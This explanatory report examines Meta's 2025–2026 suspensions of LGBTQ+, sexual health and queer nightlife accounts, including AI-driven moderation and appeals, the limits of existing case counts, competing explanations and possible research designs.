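From late 2025 to November 2026, Meta suspended accounts belonging to gay bars, trans performers, queer magazines and sexual health groups in Europe, the Americas and Australia. Many owners don't know what they would have to prove to get their accounts back, because Meta's notice doesn't identify a post or a specific rule. Meta restored many of the accounts, often only after a journalist or politician asked about them. It has admitted some mistakes but denies singling anyone out.

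### Hashtags hidden from teenagers

In early January 2025, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that for months Instagram had hidden posts under hashtags such as #gay, #lesbian, #trans and #nonbinary from users who had its sensitive content filter on. The filter is on by default for teenagers, who saw an empty page and a notice about sensitive content when they searched for one of these tags.

Meta lifted the restriction after Lorenz asked about it. The company called it a mistake and said it did not consider LGBTQ+ terms sensitive by default. The error resembled the one in YouTube's Restricted Mode in 2017 and was just as hard for the people affected to notice. Instagram had not removed any posts, so no author received a notice or had anything to appeal.

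### The removals of late 2025

Repro Uncensored, a nonprofit that tracks online censorship and helps people recover blocked accounts, published *50+ Queer Accounts Erased in One Week* (2025) about Instagram bans in the UK, the Netherlands and Belgium between 16 and 23 November. It names 15 accounts, including The Queer Agenda, a community page in Amsterdam. Several others have names that refer to stripping or sex work, such as @striptopia and @sxworkerpride, so Meta's rules on sexual content may explain some of the bans.

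Other account owners faced more serious accusations. Gegen Berlin, which has run queer parties for 15 years, said Meta deleted its account several times in 2025 for "human exploitation", a charge the club denies. It was one of more than a dozen nightlife groups that complained, according to *Global queer nightlife collectives accuse Meta of suspending accounts without cause*, an article from the music site Resident Advisor that Gegen Berlin reposted.

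In December more than 50 queer, abortion and reproductive health organisations accused Meta of a wave of censorship. In a Guardian report that Queerguru reposted as *Meta shuts down global accounts linked to abortion advice and queer content*, Meta replied that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules. It called claims of enforcement based on group affiliation "baseless" and said its policies on abortion content hadn't changed.

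The bug that briefly raised Meta's false positives in late 2025 could explain some of the November removals, but not the suspensions of the following spring and summer.

### AI in enforcement and appeals

In March, Meta (2026) announced a move to AI enforcement that will take a few years and reduce its use of outside contractors. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did, and their error rate was more than 60% lower.

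That is an improvement, but the number of wrongful removals may fall by much less than 60%. Suppose the review teams remove 100 posts, ten of them wrongly. If the new system removes 180 posts that break the rule, and 4% of all its removals are mistakes, it wrongly removes seven or eight posts instead of ten. Meta also gave one average for all users, so its figures don't show whether mistakes fell for drag performers or gay bars.

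Meta promised to keep people involved in appeals against disabled accounts, but some users had a different experience. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that included Camille Hanson, who taught English to nearly a million followers. In March Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals.

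Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. That is a fair defence of the new tools, but it doesn't help Hanson, and it suggests that the older tools were still making serious mistakes in 2026.

In Germany, Ströbele Romero asked Meta whether a person always checks an appeal, but Meta did not answer that question (*Metas Willkür unterworfen*, 2026). The EU's Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on appeals and doesn't let platforms leave them to software alone.

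### Bars, clubs and magazines

The suspensions continued through 2026. In April, Meta removed the page of Bellesa Boutique, a sex toy retailer with more than 700,000 followers, many of them women and LGBTQ+ people. Wells reports in *Instagram suspended more than 100 LGBTQ+ and sexual health accounts in April* that Meta defended the decision. GCN's *Meta faces backlash over increased censorship of LGBTQ+ content* quotes a spokesperson who cited the rules on sexual solicitation to justify blocking an account known for frank discussion of sexual health.

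In May at least five prominent queer accounts in Brazil were suspended, including that of the news site GayBlogBR. Together they had more than 1.7 million followers. Meta restored several after the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo contacted it. That month a European coalition that included BUTT Magazine and COC Nederland, a Dutch LGBTQ+ organisation, sent Meta a formal legal demand to change how it blocks accounts. Most of the coalition's accounts have since been restored, according to Wells's *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (2026). DNA's *Your Favourite Gay Bar Is Vanishing On Instagram* (2026) counted at least five venues in Sydney and Melbourne with suspended accounts by July.

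The best-documented cases are American:

| Venue | Suspended in 2026 | Reason shown to the owner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club Cobra, Los Angeles | 1 January | None reported | Back around 20 September, after the Los Angeles Times contacted Meta |
| The Stud, San Francisco | 25 July | Human trafficking | Back the same evening |
| Powerhouse, San Francisco | 27 August | None reported | Still down the next day |
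| Beaux, San Francisco | 15 September | None | Back the next day |
| Anthem, Orlando | 20 October | "Community Standards", with no post or policy named | Still down on 23 October |

The Stud's owners told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that Meta had warned them about a months-old post advertising a past party. They appealed at once but still lost the page, which had 32,000 followers, on the weekend of a street fair that brings them much of their yearly income. Local and state politicians protested. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the account was back but did not explain the suspension.

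Beaux had lost two earlier accounts, one with more than 24,000 followers, and never got either back. *Castro Nightclub Beaux Calls on Meta to Stop Shutting Down Its Instagram* (Barmann, 2026) describes the posts that preceded the third suspension as event flyers and party photos of shirtless or dancing men.

Anthem lost its page two days after Orlando's Pride weekend and lost its replacement page soon after. The owner appealed the same day and asked publicly for a human reviewer. According to The Advocate's *Why does Meta keep suspending the Instagram accounts of gay bars?* (2026), Savoy, another club in the city, had also lost its original page and a replacement.

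Catch One, a Los Angeles club founded for Black lesbians, regained its Facebook page on 10 September after a state legislator contacted Meta. Its owner estimated that ticket sales had fallen by as much as 80% while the club couldn't promote events there as usual.

### Who gets an account back

Several of these accounts returned soon after someone influential complained. The Advocate's *Meta had to be shamed into restoring queer club pages* (2026) attributes the restorations to public pressure. Alajaji (2025) reports a similar pattern in an EFF survey about abortion-related posts, where people without a direct or second-hand contact at Meta seemed much less likely to recover their content or account. The respondents chose to take part, so the survey shows a pattern among complaints and does not measure a success rate.

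Public pressure probably works because it gets a person at Meta to look at the case. If that person restores the page within a day, the first decision was probably wrong and the ordinary appeal didn't catch the mistake. But Meta may also restore a borderline account to end bad publicity, so a quick reversal doesn't prove that the account followed the rules.

Ann Austin, who founded the Hamburg arts platform PRAZZLE Arts, had no such help. She told Ströbele Romero that she had bought Meta's paid subscriptions only because they promise access to human support. She once reached a person, who couldn't help. Meta permanently disabled the account a few months later.

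### Losing an account without a warning

Meta says it disables accounts only for persistent violations or for severe safety risks, such as child abuse images or calls for violence. But Ströbele Romero found that many people had lost accounts without Meta ever objecting to their posts.

The severity of the alleged violations may explain why whole accounts were suspended. If software mistakes a nightclub photo for nudity, the club will usually lose only the photo, but if it mistakes a flyer for trafficking, the club can lose its account immediately. The Stud and Gegen Berlin both faced accusations of this more serious kind. A plausible cause, which Meta hasn't confirmed, is that flyers for trans parties and adverts for coerced sex work may both show bodies, a price, a time and an address.

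Suspending one account can also take down others linked to it. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost the Instagram pages of a queer podcast and of a business renting equipment to queer and trans artists. Meta's stated reason was that it had suspended the Facebook account linked to both. When Soza Martínez tried to appeal, a message said Meta was already reviewing documents that Soza Martínez had never sent.

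### A carousel about grandmothers

The Oversight Board's cases show more clearly how a single removal happened. In September 2025 a Brazilian woman posted a carousel of nine images on Instagram honouring older lesbians, whom she called "grandmothers". Their families had described the women's partners as close friends. Two of the images used "sapatão", a Brazilian slur for lesbians that she and others have reclaimed.

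The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* records two separate mistakes in Meta's removal of one image under its Hateful Conduct policy. Two other images contained a slur, but they fell under the policy's exception for reclaimed slurs. The removed image contained no slur, so even a reviewer who misread the word in the others had no reason to remove it.

The Board didn't establish how that happened. In an earlier case from Argentina, it had found that moderators misunderstood a post because their screens didn't show the whole carousel. In this case, Meta admitted the error only after the Board took up the woman's appeal. Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) dates the decision to 28 April 2026, about seven months after the post.

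In June the Board published five more cases in which Meta had reversed its removal of a post. Two involved queer speakers, one a Greek drag queen describing herself in a podcast clip and the other a Turkish speaker joking about shocking other Turks in Berlin. The remaining three posts were a friendly comment from Ecuador using "cholo", a rap battle in the US, and a history video from India about a hero of the Dalits, a community long oppressed under the caste system.

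The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) shows that Meta's difficulty with reclaimed slurs affects groups other than LGBTQ+ people, and only one of the five posts it covers was in English. It can't show which group loses the most posts, because it covers a handful of appeals that the Board chose.

### What the case counts contain

Most claims that the problem is growing rest on Repro Uncensored's figures:

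| Period | Cases | Who the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | 81 | Queer and reproductive health groups |
| One week in November 2025 | More than 50 | Queer accounts |
| One month in March and April 2026 | More than 70 | Queer, reproductive health and creative accounts |
| April 2026 | More than 100 | LGBTQ+, sexual health and creative accounts |
| 2026, up to about August | Nearly 400 | All of these, plus nightlife, educators and activists |

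The last figure comes from Women's Agenda's *Meta's crackdown on Australian LGBTQ+ accounts*, which reports that it is almost double the number for all of 2025. The periods overlap, so the rows can't be added together.

Repro Uncensored collects cases through a form on its website and describes its published list as a selection. This is a sensible way to help people and find patterns, but a poor way to measure a trend, because the count depends on how many people know about the form. For example, if Meta wrongly suspended 2,000 of these accounts every year, and one owner in ten filed a report in 2025 and one in five did in 2026, the count would double from 200 to 400 even though the number of wrongful suspensions stayed the same.

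Repro Uncensored's *Instagram and Facebook Censor 70+ Queer, Reproductive Health, and Creative Accounts* (2026) includes some categories that aren't specifically queer, such as artists and sexual health educators. If the count treats each page as a case, Club Cobra would account for far more than one, because Meta also suspended the accounts of around a dozen of its staff and promoters.

The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026) gives another group's count of 3,520 cases of suspensions, reduced visibility and other restrictions, about nine times Repro Uncensored's figure for 2026. The two groups count different things, and the number of accounts at risk is unknown in both cases, so these figures alone don't show whether Meta is harsher on Palestinians.

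### The campaign of November 2026

In November, GLAAD, All Out and Repro Uncensored launched a petition to Zuckerberg. All Out's *Hey Meta* says Meta has unjustly suspended hundreds of LGBTQ+ accounts worldwide. One of its examples is an account supporting LGBTQ+ people in Turkey, which Meta suspended twice in October alone.

The groups want four things from Meta:

1. an independent investigation of its software, including the effect of mass reporting
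2. restoration of accounts that broke no rule, with faster appeals that people review
3. safeguards against repeated false flags
4. a public explanation with a timetable for repairs

The Advocate's *GLAAD launches campaign urging Meta to stop censoring LGBTQ+ accounts* (2026) quotes a GLAAD spokesperson arguing that restoring accounts afterwards isn't an adequate answer to a problem Meta knows is systemic. This argument doesn't depend on proving bias, because a bar that loses its page for nine months suffers the same harm whether or not Meta treats other businesses equally badly.

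The petition also says the suspensions disproportionately disrupt LGBTQ+ and similar groups. This claim needs a comparison, which the case counts can't provide.

### Three hundred accounts

Suppose there are 100,000 queer accounts and 10 million others, and Meta wrongly suspends 300 of the queer ones in a year. These numbers are invented. Whether queer users fare worse depends on a number that no campaign collects, the wrongful suspensions among everyone else:

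| Other accounts wrongly suspended | Rate for others | Rate for queer accounts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | Three times as high for queer accounts |
| 30,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | No difference |
| 60,000 | 0.6% | 0.3% | Half as high for queer accounts |

Every row has the same 300 cases. A campaigner could document each one perfectly, with screenshots and apologies from Meta, and still not know which row is true, even with 600 cases instead of 300.

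The Stud, Beaux, Powerhouse and the SF Eagle, all queer venues in San Francisco, have lost accounts since 2025. If the city has about 40 gay bars, that is at least one in ten. If Meta had suspended the city's other bars at the same rate, someone would probably have noticed. This is the best reason to suspect a real disparity, at least for nightlife, but it is still weak because local reporters were looking for gay bars in particular, and other bars probably post fewer photos of shirtless crowds.

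### Four explanations

The first explanation is that Meta's software makes mistakes with everybody, and LGBTQ+ people are well organised and notice the mistakes that affect them. Hanson's English lessons support this, as does the case of Athenia Rodney, whose Juneteenth group lost its accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. A business consultant also told Ströbele Romero that Meta's AI suspends people for the wildest reasons. General error certainly explains some suspensions, but the software could still make mistakes more often with queer accounts.

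The newest AI can't be the whole cause either. The November 2025 removals came before Meta's March announcement, and so did New Year's Day, when Club Cobra lost its page.

The rules on sexual content are a more likely source of an actual disparity. When Meta gave a reason, it cited sexual solicitation, and many of the affected accounts belong to leather bars, sex educators and sex workers. *Meta Suspends Another Queer SF Venue's Accounts Amid Growing Censorship Concerns* (Maxwell, 2026), an article in the San Francisco outlet SFist, describes a clear example. A man in Virginia had just seen a paid advert on Facebook for PrEP, medication that prevents HIV, and shared it on the Gay Pride page he runs. The advert showed muscular men in swimming briefs. Facebook removed his post under its rules on nudity or sexual activity and suspended the page.

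If this explanation is correct, the suspensions could have happened without hostility from anyone at Meta, as with the earlier removals of trans people's photos, when the written guidance itself caused the error. Straight swingers' clubs and lingerie shops should also lose accounts at a similar rate, but nobody has checked this.

The Stud's owners suspect coordinated reporting, and state senator Scott Wiener blamed "right wing extremists" for the suspension. The fake-name reports of 2014 are a precedent, and Meta has relied more on user reports for less severe violations since January 2025. The post's age also fits this explanation, because a stranger searching through old events would find such posts. But Meta could also have run a new classifier over old posts, which would look the same to the owners. Meta can see who reported the post and when, but it hasn't disclosed this.

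One explanation for the suspensions is that Meta is deliberately suppressing queer and progressive accounts to please the Trump administration. People who hold this view point to the looser hate speech rules of January 2025 and to Meta's suspension of the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against Trump, during a national day of action on 17 October 2026. According to the No Kings Coalition (2026), the page disappeared at about 1:30 pm and returned at 3:03 pm, but administrators couldn't get in until 5:41 pm. Meta admitted that it had wrongly taken the account down and cited a "technical glitch" and automated systems. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that the Oversight Board criticised the company over this and over removals linked to Brazil's election.

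This is weak evidence of a deliberate choice, since a company that wanted to silence a protest would gain little from a 90-minute suspension that made headlines. Queer users also aren't the only ones who report losing accounts. In the survey by Haimson's team, conservatives did so about as often as trans people.

The claim that Meta neglects errors affecting queer venues is harder to dismiss than the claim that it suspends them deliberately. Meta chooses which mistakes to fix first and how many staff handle appeals. If it puts less effort into these errors than into those affecting advertisers, the venues will suffer more even if nobody orders a suspension. Internal documents could show whether this has happened.

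Several explanations may apply to the same account. A hostile user could report a party flyer, a classifier could mistake it for trafficking content, and an automated appeal review could repeat the error.

Meta's best defence is that trafficking and child exploitation are real, that victims can't wait for a lengthy investigation, and that restoring an account is easier than rescuing a victim. This justifies suspending accounts before checking them in the most serious cases, but it doesn't justify taking nine months to check or not telling owners which post led to the suspension.

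### The data that exist

Meta's published precision figures cover pieces of content, so they don't show what share of disabled accounts hadn't broken a rule. In 2024, the Board asked Meta to publish its audits of how accurately it enforces its rules on hate, in a form that allows comparison between languages. By June 2026, Meta had launched the first version of a new measuring system but had not shared the data.

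The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a "clear and specific" reason for a restriction. Meta told Ströbele Romero that it does so, although several account owners she interviewed had received only vague notices. Platforms must also submit a statement about each restriction to a public European Commission database. The statement gives the type of restriction, such as an account suspension, the rule behind it, and whether software found the violation or made the decision. The largest platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are in each official EU language.

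A researcher could use the database to check whether suspensions for sexual solicitation rose in spring 2026 and how many were fully automated. It can't show how many affected queer users, because platforms are not allowed to include personal data in the statements. The statements also don't show whether Meta's decisions were correct.

Studying bars would avoid the privacy problem, because gay bars publicly identify themselves as gay. Researchers could check the pages of gay bars and of other bars with similar followings every week for a year, recording which disappeared and which came back. If Instagram suspended 6% of the gay bars and 2% of the others, a sample of about 400 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Matching the bars by how much skin their photos show would help to separate the effect of the sexual content rules from other factors.

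That study wouldn't show why a page disappeared. The Act also lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms, and Meta's logs would record the post that triggered each suspension, the reports against it and whether a person reviewed it.
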